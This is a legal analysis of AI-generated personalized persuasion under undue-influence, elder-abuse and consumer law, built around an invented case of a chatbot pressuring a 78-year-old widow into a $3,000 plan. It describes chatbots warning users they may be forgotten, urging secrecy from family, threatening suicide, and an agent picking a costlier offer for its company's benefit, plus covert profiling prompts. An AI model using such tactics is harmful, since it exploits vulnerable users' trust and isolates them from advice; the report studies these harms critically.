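# Legal limits on AI-generated personalized persuasion: undue influence, unconscionability and dark-pattern law

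## What personalized AI persuasion is, and a case to test the law on

Personalized AI persuasion is the use of a language model to write a message or hold a conversation tailored to what someone knows or infers about the person they want to influence. Salespeople have long adapted their pitches to the customer, and advertisers have long sorted audiences by age and income. Language models have made tailoring cheap enough that a company can now give every customer an individual pitch, using software that also answers objections at any hour. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, calls this the "industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026).

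The law against exploiting people's weaknesses developed around human persuaders, such as an adviser with too much sway over a client or a relative at a sickbed. There are three kinds of such law. Undue influence lets a person undo a contract or gift that someone obtained by improper pressure or abuse of trust. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a bargain that exploits a weaker party or is grossly one-sided. Consumer law forbids unfair business practices even when no statement was false, and regulators have used it against dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Whether any of these rules applies to a language model depends a good deal on what the model did and how, so this section explains how AI persuasion works before the report turns to the law.

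### How a model fits a message to a person

Because a language model continues the text it receives, the simplest way to tailor its replies is to put facts about the user into that text. These facts usually go in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company writes and the user normally never sees. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts from a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Everyone first filled in a long survey about their income, life events, politics and personality. For one group, a second model turned the answers into a plain-English profile (a high neuroticism score became "often worries or feels stressed"), which the researchers put in the system prompt.

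The instructions that came with the profile told the model to be subtle and to give very few generic replies. If the user likes quiet places, for example, the model should recommend the library as a quiet spot to study without mentioning the preference. It should also not directly state that it has the survey. The same prompt required the model to name the personal facts it was using in its reasoning trace, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Someone reading the log would therefore see the tailoring, while the user would see only a helpful suggestion. The study dealt with relationships and nobody was selling anything, but the same technique could be used for sales too.

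Memory works in much the same way. For another group, a model summarized each day's conversation, recording details about the user as finely as it could, and the researchers put the running summary into the next day's prompt. A memory built for persuasion can hold more. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that stores four things about each persona it tries to persuade: what happened in past sessions, how trusting and receptive the persona is now, which strategies have worked, and what concessions the persona has made in negotiation. Before each reply, the system retrieves the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. The model that writes the reply is "frozen", meaning that its internal weights never change, so everything the system has learned about the persona is in the stored entries.

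A model can also infer a personal profile from ordinary conversation, without a survey. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for every personal attribute a conversation suggests, each with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The prompt allows guesses scored as low as 0.1, which it describes as very speculative but plausible. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested a similar profiler in persuasive dialogues. It trained a small model to predict a client's education, occupation, speaking style and other traits from as little as the opening message, and persuasion succeeded more often with the profiler than without it. The clients in the training conversations were language models, so the result is weak evidence about people.

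A model's inferences about real people can be badly wrong. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves and had a model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It classified half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or above in the correct age bracket, partly because it took contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Software may therefore mistake an old person who never mentions her age for a young one, which matters for any legal rule that depends on what the stronger party knew about the weaker one.

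The last route is to train the model itself instead of changing the prompt. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes how his company built Javo, a sales agent it sells. The company started from an open model and trained it to reproduce the seller's side of real commercial conversations. It then assembled 190,000 pairs of replies, each pair taken from conversations that had reached a similar point. One reply in each pair came before a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. The company then trained the model to favour the first kind of reply.

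A signal like this records whether a sale followed a reply, but not why the customer bought. A reply that frightened a customer into buying counts the same as one that informed a customer who then bought. Tannenbaum's company evidently saw the problem, since it added 34,000 training examples of constraints, such as making no claims absent from the catalogue, and filtered out false urgency and invented reviews. It also kept the agent from asking about or inferring age, health or financial hardship. The company chose these safeguards, and another seller could leave them out.

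Models can also learn tactics that nobody wrote down. *Learning to Sell* (2026) reports on a seller model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. The reward was the seller's surplus, roughly its gain from the deals it made. The model learned to find out how much different buyers valued each product and to steer products towards those who valued them most, although the reward did not specify that strategy. Models can also be rewarded for changing opinions. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried personalizing political arguments through prompts, further training and reward models, which score candidate replies. Experiments disagree on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive.

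### Where companies use it

Sales agents are the most direct commercial use. In June, Meta (2026) opened its Business Agent to businesses of all sizes. The agent answers customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, recommends products from a catalogue, books appointments and closes sales. Meta said more than one million businesses were already using it. In a report Meta (2026) published in July, Nicola Mendelsohn, who heads its global business group, described an agent that knows the customer "from the entire relationship". That is marketing language, and the June announcement does not specify which customer data the agent reads. The tool in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Sales*, from November 2026, researches prospects and helps human sellers prepare their pitches, but the sellers still talk to customers themselves.

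Chatbot advertising personalizes which ad a user sees more than how the ad is worded. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The topic of the current conversation helps determine which ad appears. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and stored memories can also affect the choice if the user has ad personalization switched on. The ad appears below the answer under a label. OpenAI states that ads do not influence the answers, that advertisers never see the chats, and that no ads run near conversations about health or politics. If so, the ad resembles ordinary targeted advertising based on unusually intimate data, and the model's answers do not promote the product. In May 2026, Teeny thought AI was still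 more useful for targeting ads than for personalizing messages.

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI service built to sustain a personal relationship with its user. Many of these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that all three bring in more when users stay longer. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded what new users encounter in five popular apps. In Paradot, a researcher learned that the character was forming memories, clicked to see them and was shown an offer to upgrade instead. In Replika, the companion appears behind the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys things for it.

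Neither of those sales moments requires the company to know anything about the user. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) distinguishes personalization, which adapts a system to the individual, from personality, the human-like traits it can show everyone. Companions have both. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) mostly concerns personality. It describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense. The idea comes from interviews with 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, and from chat excerpts that most of them shared. The sample is small, but the accounts and chats include companions that claimed to need the user's care and one that threatened suicide when the user proposed ending the relationship. Users' families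 were already suing over such products in 2024, and New York and California passed statutes on them in 2025.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Not all of this is objectionable, and the law needs a way to tell a good sales talk from an abusive one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws on earlier philosophical work to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation and coercion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. Deception, which the paper treats as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, so someone who signs under threat may still be reasoning well about the options left.

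Manipulation is a contested term. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence another person's decisions by targeting and exploiting their "decision-making vulnerabilities". *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three scholars, opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think the harm to autonomy is deeper than the loss of money, because the manipulated person no longer decides for reasons of their own.

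The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, whether or not anything is hidden. De Freitas and his co-authors give an example of what an AI companion might say to a departing user: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." This appeal is clearly manipulative under Sunstein's definition because it openly uses guilt in place of a reason to stay. Under the covert-influence definition, it is manipulative only if something is concealed, such as the company's interest in a longer session. Several philosophers have rejected the secrecy requirement because a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it as one. Sunstein's definition, however, leaves open how much deliberation is "sufficient". Much ordinary advertising, such as perfume advertising, engages nobody's deliberation,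 and few people want courts to undo every purchase it prompts.

Akbulut, Elasmar and their colleagues add a distinction more directly relevant to the law, between harm from the process of manipulation and harm from its outcome. The process is harmful because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, even if the outcome is not, as when someone is tricked into a good bargain. Some legal rules concern the harmful process, others concern the harmful outcome, and some require both.

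### Ruth's lifetime plan

The following case is invented.

Ruth is 78 and widowed. For six months she has talked every day to a companion chatbot that costs $15 a month. The chatbot's stored memory includes her fear of being alone, and the company has instructed the model to raise sales. One evening the chatbot urges Ruth to replace her monthly subscription with a $3,000 lifetime plan. It tells her it may otherwise forget her and advises her not to tell her daughter about the purchase. Ruth buys the plan.

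At $15 a month, $3,000 pays for 200 months, or 16 years and 8 months, so Ruth would be in her mid-nineties before the plan saved her money. If she instead kept the $3,000 in an account earning 4% a year and paid the monthly fee from it, the money would last about 27 and a half years. A rise in the monthly fee would shorten both periods. But the service would also have to keep running that long, and Rauh and her colleagues note that popular companion apps frequently shut down.

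The sentence about forgetting is the hardest part of the pitch to classify. If subscribers on the cheaper monthly plan keep their saved memories, the sentence is misleading at best, and the chatbot has probably deceived Ruth. If the company does erase their old memories, the sentence is accurate and looks more like a threat to take away something she has come to depend on. Either way, it works by playing on her fear. Ruth can hear the appeal, but she cannot see the memory entry or the instruction to raise sales, so the pitch meets even a definition of manipulation that requires something hidden. The advice about her daughter gives Ruth no reason to buy, and it keeps away the person most likely to do the arithmetic.

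Nobody at the company wrote those sentences. The instruction set a goal and left the method to the model. Akbulut, Elasmar and their colleagues tested a similar condition, in which a model received a covert goal but no direction to use manipulative tactics. A sales manager who gave staff the same instruction could at least ask the employee afterwards what they had in mind.

Two variants of the case each change one feature. In the first, every customer gets the same pitch, word for word, including the warning about forgetting and the advice to keep the purchase from family, so a cheerful student of 22 reads what Ruth reads. This removes the personalization but keeps the pressure. If a rule condemns Ruth's original purchase but not a purchase in this variant, the reason must be the tailoring or something else about Ruth's position.

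In the second variant, the chatbot still uses what it knows about Ruth, but it gives only accurate reasons that fit her needs. It might point out that she talks to it every day and that a single payment would spare her a monthly bill. It does not mention forgetting her or bring up her daughter, except perhaps to suggest that Ruth ask her daughter about the plan. This is personalized persuasion without the manipulation, and most people would call it good service if the plan suited her. But the chatbot could still leave out the 200 months without saying anything false.

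## What a claimant must show to prove undue influence

Ruth's most obvious claim is undue influence. In such cases, English judges still start from the Court of Appeal's 1887 decision in *Allcard v. Skinner*. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave the order her property. She left in 1879 and eventually sued to get it back. The Spectator reported that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

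The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) quotes the *Allcard* judgments. Lord Justice Lindley found no proof that the head of the sisterhood had used her power over Miss Allcard, beyond the influence that came with her position. He still thought Miss Allcard could have recalled her gifts once she left, because she had made them under a pressure she could not resist while it lasted. Nobody independent had told her that her vows were not legally binding, or that she could not recover her property if she changed her mind. She lost because she sued six years after leaving, and a majority of the judges held that the delay barred her claim.

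### Actual and presumed undue influence

The leading modern authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, described two kinds of misconduct. The first, actual undue influence, involves open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and the claimant must prove it happened. The second arises from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. This may involve no threat and little persuasion, since someone who trusts an adviser may agree to whatever the adviser suggests.

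Abuse of trust is hard to prove directly, so a claimant can instead show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court will then infer undue influence unless the other party produces satisfactory evidence against it. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence.

Lord Nicholls compared the inference to the negligence rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness, but stressed that the claimant still carries the overall burden of proof at the end of the trial. A year later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal went further and required the person who benefited to prove that nobody had abused the trust. The difference could decide a case where the evidence is evenly balanced.

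Trust and confidence can exist in almost any relationship. The House of Lords refused to draw up a complete list of such relationships, and Lord Nicholls said the doctrine also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person, whether or not the relationship was one of trust. A bank does not normally have this kind of influence over a customer, but a particular banker may acquire it.

Courts automatically presume that parents have influence over their children, guardians over their wards, trustees over their beneficiaries, solicitors over their clients, and doctors over their patients. A claimant in one of these relationships does not have to prove that she trusted the other person, and the stronger party cannot rebut the presumption by showing that she was independent-minded. But the presumption establishes only that influence existed, so a client or patient must still point to a transaction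 that calls for explanation. The presumption does not cover husbands and wives, because it is not strange for one to give the other a large benefit. It does not cover a salesman and his customer either, so the customer must prove that she trusted him.

Under Lindley's test, which Lord Nicholls adopted, a transaction calls for explanation if the gift is too large for friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without such a test, courts would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable party, the more convincing the explanation has to be. A wife who guarantees her husband's business debts receives nothing for it on paper, but she may have a motive to do so because she lives off the same business. Lord Nicholls therefore thought that such guarantees do not ordinarily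 call for explanation.

### What counts as independent advice

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that an independent adviser explained the transaction to the claimant beforehand. Lord Nicholls noted that a person can fully understand a large gift and still be making it under someone else's influence, so the court has to ask whether the advice freed her from that influence.

*Niersmans v Pesticcio* (Court of Appeal, 2004) shows how a solicitor's involvement can fail this test. Bernard, a man with learning difficulties living in a nursing home, gave his sister Maureen the house he had inherited from their mother. A solicitor had met him several times, at Maureen's request. According to Estates Gazette's report of the case, *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the solicitor had not explained his options or considered whether he might be under undue influence. She also had not pointed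 out the disadvantage of giving the house away without putting Maureen under any legal obligation to him. The court upheld the order undoing the gift, holding that advice must be relevant and effective enough to give the person independence of judgment.

Independent legal advice is not compulsory. The England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that the recipient might conceivably explain a gift fully enough for the giver to decide freely. But if the recipient has no other evidence of the giver's independence, independent advice to the giver may be the only way to keep the gift.

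### Does the person who benefits have to do wrong?

Susan Osborn, the neighbour in *Hammond*, seems to have meant well, at least at first. She found Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher of 72, holding on to railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. Afterwards she did his shopping and had tea with him, and later she provided two meals a day. He offered her his savings several times, and she politely said nothing. In 1999, in hospital after a fall, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money.

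Pritler's gift to Osborn came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. Cashing in investments to make the gift exposed him to almost £50,000 in tax, when he had only about £27,000 in cash left. Osborn never told him the total or discussed the tax, and nobody else advised him. The trial judge let her keep the money because the gift had been Pritler's own idea and she had put no pressure on him. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that he had not given the gift "full, free and informed thought".

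A court can undo a gift even if nobody could criticize the recipient's conduct. Osborn's lawyer argued that a recipient who had behaved unimpeachably should keep the gift, but Sir Martin Nourse rejected this because courts intervene as a matter of public policy, to prevent the abuse of trusting relationships. His decision did not strictly depend on this point, since he thought Osborn's conduct was open to criticism. She had lied to the family's solicitors after Pritler died. But Lord Justice Mummery held the same in *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, where Maureen's lawyer insisted that she had done nothing wrong.

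The Canadian law professor Neyers (2004) objected on the day of that judgment in *Undue Influence*, a message to an online discussion group for lawyers. If undue influence is not a wrong, he asked, why should a court intervene, and why should anyone have to look after another person's interests? If the answer was public policy, he wanted to know which policy, and why it outweighed the need for certainty.

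Neyers has support in the House of Lords, where Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. He treated the presumption as a way of inferring that the stronger party put their own interests first and behaved unfairly. A defendant who proved they had behaved fairly should therefore win.

These readings are closer than they sound, because a person can do wrong without meaning to. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as a restraint on the recipient's conscience. The recipient may not keep a gift made under their influence unless the giver had a full opportunity to take outside advice. By that standard, Osborn did wrong by accepting nearly £300,000 from a sick man without telling him the amount, even if she was fond of him. The dispute matters more when the recipient has taken every reasonable care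 and the court still doubts that the giver acted freely. After *Hammond* and *Niersmans*, an English court would probably undo that gift, while a judge who thinks the doctrine punishes wrongdoing would probably let it stand. The dispute also matters for software, which may have no intentions to judge.

### American versions of the doctrine

Many American courts use the definition of undue influence in section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute that binds a court only if the court adopts it. Section 177 defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare.

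Maine's highest court adopted this definition in *Russo v. Miller*, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. A woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold land at a grossly inadequate price, without independent advice, after people secretly acting for the buyers persuaded her to sell. The court held that she could undo the sale.

In California, a claimant may not need to show a relationship of confidence or authority. The contract statute, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), covers misuse of confidence or authority, taking unfair advantage of someone's "weakness of mind", and taking grossly oppressive advantage of their distress. The California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) applied it to a schoolteacher arrested on charges of homosexual activity. Donald Odorizzi had just been questioned and released on bail, and had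 not slept for 40 hours, when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. By his account, they told him to resign immediately and said there was no time to see a lawyer. If he refused, they would dismiss him and publicize the arrest. He signed the resignation, and a court later dismissed the criminal charges.

The judges described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It combines a person's undue susceptibility with excessive pressure from someone else, and a lot of one can make up for less of the other. Susceptibility does not have to amount to incapacity, and age, illness or emotional anguish may be enough. For pressure, the court listed seven signs, several of which usually appear together:

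- The persuader raises the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete it in an unusual place.
- The persuader insists on finishing at once.
- The persuader dwells on the bad consequences of delay.
- Several people work on one person.
- The person has no outside adviser there.
- The persuader tells them there is no time to consult one.

One of the court's examples was a Michigan case in which a broker and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning and insisted that the whole deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. The court also gave examples of persuasion that the law allows. A woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and a man who buys desert land after a glowing pitch cannot undo the purchase. The judges thought a complaint of excessive pressure would have been extremely unlikely if the superintendent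 had called Odorizzi into his office a day or two later and given him a night to think and consult a lawyer. They decided only that Odorizzi's allegations, if true, supported a claim, so he still had to prove them.

California has a second, newer definition. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, describe a 2010 study that found common features in legal and social-service writing on coercive persuasion. Four years later a statute with a similar structure took effect. Its text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and produces an inequitable result. The court must consider four factors:

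- **Vulnerability:** the victim's age, illness, isolation, dependency or distress, for example, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it.
- **Apparent authority:** the influencer's standing as, say, a relative, carer, adviser or expert.
- **Tactics:** such as using affection, haste or secrecy, or controlling the victim's contact with others.
- **Equity of the result:** what the victim lost, what they received in return, and whether the transaction departed from their earlier intentions or habits.

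An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. The California Legislature's *Undue influence* (2013) introduced the four factors into the probate code and the law on elder abuse. Contract disputes still use the definition from 1872, the one in *Odorizzi*, according to Quinn and Heisler. At 78, Ruth could therefore rely on the four factors in a claim of financial elder abuse in California, but a claim to undo her contract would start from the older definition.

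### When someone outside the contract did the persuading

The persuader is not always the other party to the contract. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband told his wife that a second mortgage on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it. His company's overdraft later passed £154,000, and the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full. The bank could recover only £60,000, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). A wife in her position has a claim against the bank if the husband acted as its agent, or if the bank had notice of his wrongdoing.

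In these cases, a bank can be on notice without actually knowing of any undue influence. The House of Lords held in *Etridge* that a bank is on notice of the risk whenever one person guarantees another's debts and their relationship is not commercial. The bank does not have to investigate the relationship, but it must take modest steps to protect the guarantor, chiefly by having the guarantor's solicitor confirm in writing that he has explained the transaction and its risks. A bank that does not take these steps may lose its security if the guarantor proves undue influence.

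*Waller-Edwards* applied the same rule to a joint loan that was only partly for one partner's benefit. About £39,500 of the £384,000 paid off the man's car loan and credit card. The lower courts thought this too small to put the bank on notice, but the UK Supreme Court held that anything more than a trivial amount is enough.

The *O'Brien* rule is designed for guarantees, where the lender can see that one person is taking on a risk for another, so applying it to ordinary sales would be a stretch. The American rule is more general. Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability* reproduces the Restatement's rule for duress by a third party, and section 177 treats undue influence the same way. The victim can undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the pressure, and gave value or materially relied on the deal.

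### A salesman who befriends Ruth

Suppose a man named Paul had sold Ruth her lifetime plan. He works for a company that sells companionship calls at the same prices as the chatbot, and he has phoned her every day for six months. His pitch is much like the chatbot's. He warns her that they may lose touch if she doesn't buy the plan, and advises her not to tell her daughter. The table lists what a court would need to know.

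| Element | Useful evidence | Paul and Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and confidence, or an exploited vulnerability | How often they spoke; whether she asked his advice, especially about money; whom else she relied on | Six months of daily calls help, but she should show reliance as well as affection |
| A transaction that calls for explanation | The price, her savings, her life expectancy, the cheaper alternative | At 78 she has paid for 200 months in advance |
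| Independent advice, which Paul must show if he relies on it | Who advised her, what they knew, whether they were independent of him | Nobody advised her, and he discouraged her from telling her daughter |
| Excessive pressure, if she claims actual undue influence or relies on *Odorizzi* | Recordings, messages, the timing of the call, what he said about delay | He warned of losing touch and urged secrecy, but did not insist that she buy that night |
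| The company's responsibility | His contract, his commission, his sales instructions | He was selling on its behalf |

Ruth's best claim is presumed undue influence, but she can't be certain of proving either of the facts it requires. Osborn conceded that Pritler trusted her, so *Hammond* does not establish how much friendship is enough. Lord Nicholls's usual example was a person who relied on someone else to manage her finances, and Paul never managed Ruth's. Her case would be stronger if she had asked him about bills or other purchases. The price could also be a problem, because Pritler gave away nearly all his liquid assets, whereas $3,000 may be a small part of Ruth's, and people do buy lifetime memberships for convenience. Her age and the 200 months make convenience a poor explanation, though a court might still hesitate if she is rich.

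The pressure is harder to establish. Of the seven signs in *Odorizzi*, only the warning about delay and the absence of an adviser are clearly present. An evening call to Ruth's home was normal for them, and Paul worked alone. A judge could see a man taking advantage of a lonely woman's weakness, or something closer to the saleswoman and the dress. California's elder-abuse factors fit Ruth's case better because they expressly include isolation, affection and secrecy.

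If the presumption arises, Paul's best defence would be evidence that he had explained the 200 months, encouraged Ruth to ask her daughter or someone else independent, and given her time to do it. He did the opposite. Evidence that he was fond of her would not rebut the presumption in an English court that followed *Hammond*. The company also could not keep the contract by showing that it never listened to the calls, because Paul was its agent.

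## Whether a language model can exercise undue influence

If the chatbot takes Paul's place again, most of Ruth's evidence stays the same. The main difference is that Paul has motives and can answer questions about them in court, while the chatbot is software. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot can exercise undue influence. *AI chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reviewed American cases over chatbot harm up to October 25 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

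*Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports an insurer's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a lawsuit she had settled. The insurer sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement contract, abuse of process and practising law without a licence, but did not plead undue influence.

In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, the Australian legal scholars Paterson and Bant (2026) explain why the doctrine fits AI awkwardly. Courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, but AI is not sentient and pursues human-defined purposes without understanding them. Whether that defeats Ruth's claim depends on what each element of the doctrine requires.

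### Trust in a machine

*A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (Faraoni, 2024), a doctoral thesis on English and Italian law, gives the most detailed argument that undue influence does not apply to AI. In one example, a company that sells sleeping pills targets a father who sleeps badly but distrusts pills. It learns from his data that he spends money when his baby's safety is at stake. Its software shows him true stories about exhausted parents whose babies were hurt and then, just before he takes the baby on a long drive, an advertisement about men who sleep well and protect their families. He buys the pills. Faraoni thinks the father could not rely on undue influence, because he never noticed that anything was influencing him and so had no relationship with it.

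That seems right for the father, but Ruth talks to her chatbot every day. Faraoni contrasts the relationships that courts have protected, in which one person learns the other's weaknesses through the relationship, with his imagined software, which collects data on someone who is unaware of it. Ruth revealed her fear of being alone to the chatbot in their conversations, so her case is much closer to the protected cases than to the father's.

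Faraoni also objects that the relationships in the case law are all between humans. That is a fair description of the cases so far, but in *Etridge* the House of Lords refused to draw up a complete list of relationships, so a judge could add one.

The trust does not have to be mutual either. Clare Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* treats the bond with an AI companion as a relationship because the user experiences it as one, even though the software feels nothing. Some users say they feel closer to their companion than to their best human friend. What matters is whether Ruth relied on the chatbot. Its lack of feeling should not matter, because a solicitor can have influence even over a client he dislikes.

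As with Paul, affection may not be enough. But people ask chatbots about bills, medicines and letters from the bank, which they would seldom discuss with a man who sells phone calls. If Ruth asked her chatbot whether to renew her insurance and then did what it suggested, her situation would be close to Lord Nicholls's usual example, in which someone relies on another person to manage her money. She may also find her reliance easier to prove than she would with Paul, provided the company kept the conversations.

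The relationship could be with the model, the company or both. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington says users feel tied to a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company." The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes a triangle of user, AI and developer. The developer chooses and can change the system's persona, memory and goals, while the user cannot check whose interests those choices serve. On this view, Ruth's confidence in the chatbot is also confidence in the company, even if she never thinks about it.

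Paul's employer could not keep the contract even if the customer trusted only Paul and knew nothing about the employer. The same reasoning would apply if the company argued that Ruth trusted the character and not the business behind it. A chatbot cannot own $3,000 or be a party to a sale, so the practical question is whether the company may keep what it gained through the chatbot's influence. If one business runs the app and another supplies the model, Lange would place each duty on whichever business controls the relevant choice. In Ruth's case, the company that runs the app gave the instruction to raise sales.

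### Influence without intention

The company would next argue that nobody meant to exploit Ruth, because the model has no intentions and the staff only asked for more sales. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think this kind of argument should fail. They compare AI programs to agents who act for someone else and create risks but have no intentions, and they think the people and companies who use the programs should answer for those risks.

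Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to judge an AI program's conduct, both of which the law already uses for humans and corporations. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for considering a speaker's actual state of mind is to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech, and that this reason doesn't apply to a program because it can't be frightened. They also think that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lighten anyone's legal duty.

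Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, and they are proposing what the law should be. But their proposal is less necessary for undue influence, which already depends little on intention. An English court that followed *Hammond*, where Osborn lost the gift despite having put no pressure on Pritler, would not need to find a motive in the software. A judge who preferred Lord Nicholls's view, that undue influence involves some impropriety, could look for it in the company's conduct. The company told the model to raise sales, gave it information about Ruth's fears, and apparently set no limit on how it used that information.

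Ruth could also try to prove actual undue influence, which does not require a transaction that calls for explanation. Faraoni takes the elements from a 1990 Court of Appeal case about the bank BCCI. One party must have been able to influence the other and must have done so, the influence must have been undue, and it must have produced the transaction. None of these elements is a state of mind. Faraoni lists moral blackmail and a threat to abandon someone among the conduct that English courts have treated as undue. A warning that the chatbot may forget Ruth resembles a threat to abandon her. However, the House of Lords has called actual undue influence "a species of fraud", and a judge who took the phrase seriously might want evidence that someone at the company knew what the chatbot was doing.

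Agency law, which makes a company responsible for what people like Paul do, may not apply neatly to AI because, as Christina Lee notes in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, it presumes that agents are human. Ruth's company should not escape responsibility on that ground, since software that a company runs to make its own sales is part of its own conduct. Lee is concerned with AI agents that act for a user while their developers, whom she calls "shadow principals", influence them from behind the scenes.

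### When the money goes to someone else

Ruth paid the company, so it benefited. That alone proves little, because every seller makes money from a sale. A court would look mainly at what the plan cost Ruth and what she got for it.

Suppose instead that the chatbot persuades Ruth to buy a $3,000 cruise from an advertiser, which pays the chatbot company a commission. Her contract is with the advertiser. Under the American rule on pressure from third parties, an innocent advertiser that supplied the cruise could hold her to the contract. An advertiser that paid specifically to reach lonely widows would have trouble showing that it was innocent. In England, Ruth would probably have to prove that the chatbot company was the advertiser's agent or that the advertiser had notice of the influence. Undoing the purchase would not by itself take the commission away from the chatbot company.

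Presumed undue influence is even harder to establish when the sum is small. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. But an extra $25 does not call for explanation in the *Etridge* sense, so the buyer could not rely on the presumption.

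Now suppose the chatbot urges Ruth to give $3,000 to her nephew. He has given nothing in return, so under the American rule his good faith alone would not protect the gift. If he set up the chatbot and told it to ask for money, the influence is his, just as if he had written her a letter. The case is odd if nobody arranged the suggestion, because the company gains nothing and no human being wanted the gift. The model may have produced the suggestion because Ruth had said that her nephew was short of money.

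Scholars disagree about the purpose of the doctrine, and their disagreement would decide this case. As Faraoni recounts, Rick Bigwood bases undue influence on the defendant's abuse of a relationship, while Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin base it on the claimant's excessive dependence, which impairs her consent. On Bigwood's view, the nephew probably keeps the money because nobody is to blame. On Birks and Chin's view, Ruth's dependence could be enough for her to recover it. *Hammond* offers her some support, but Pritler trusted the person who received his gift, whereas Ruth trusted software that received nothing.

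### Fiduciary duties as an alternative

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first in a particular role, as a lawyer does for a client. Undue influence lets Ruth undo one transaction, while a fiduciary duty would govern the company's conduct throughout the relationship. Lange stresses that a company could breach this duty without harming anyone. The duty would therefore cover the commission and the extra $25.

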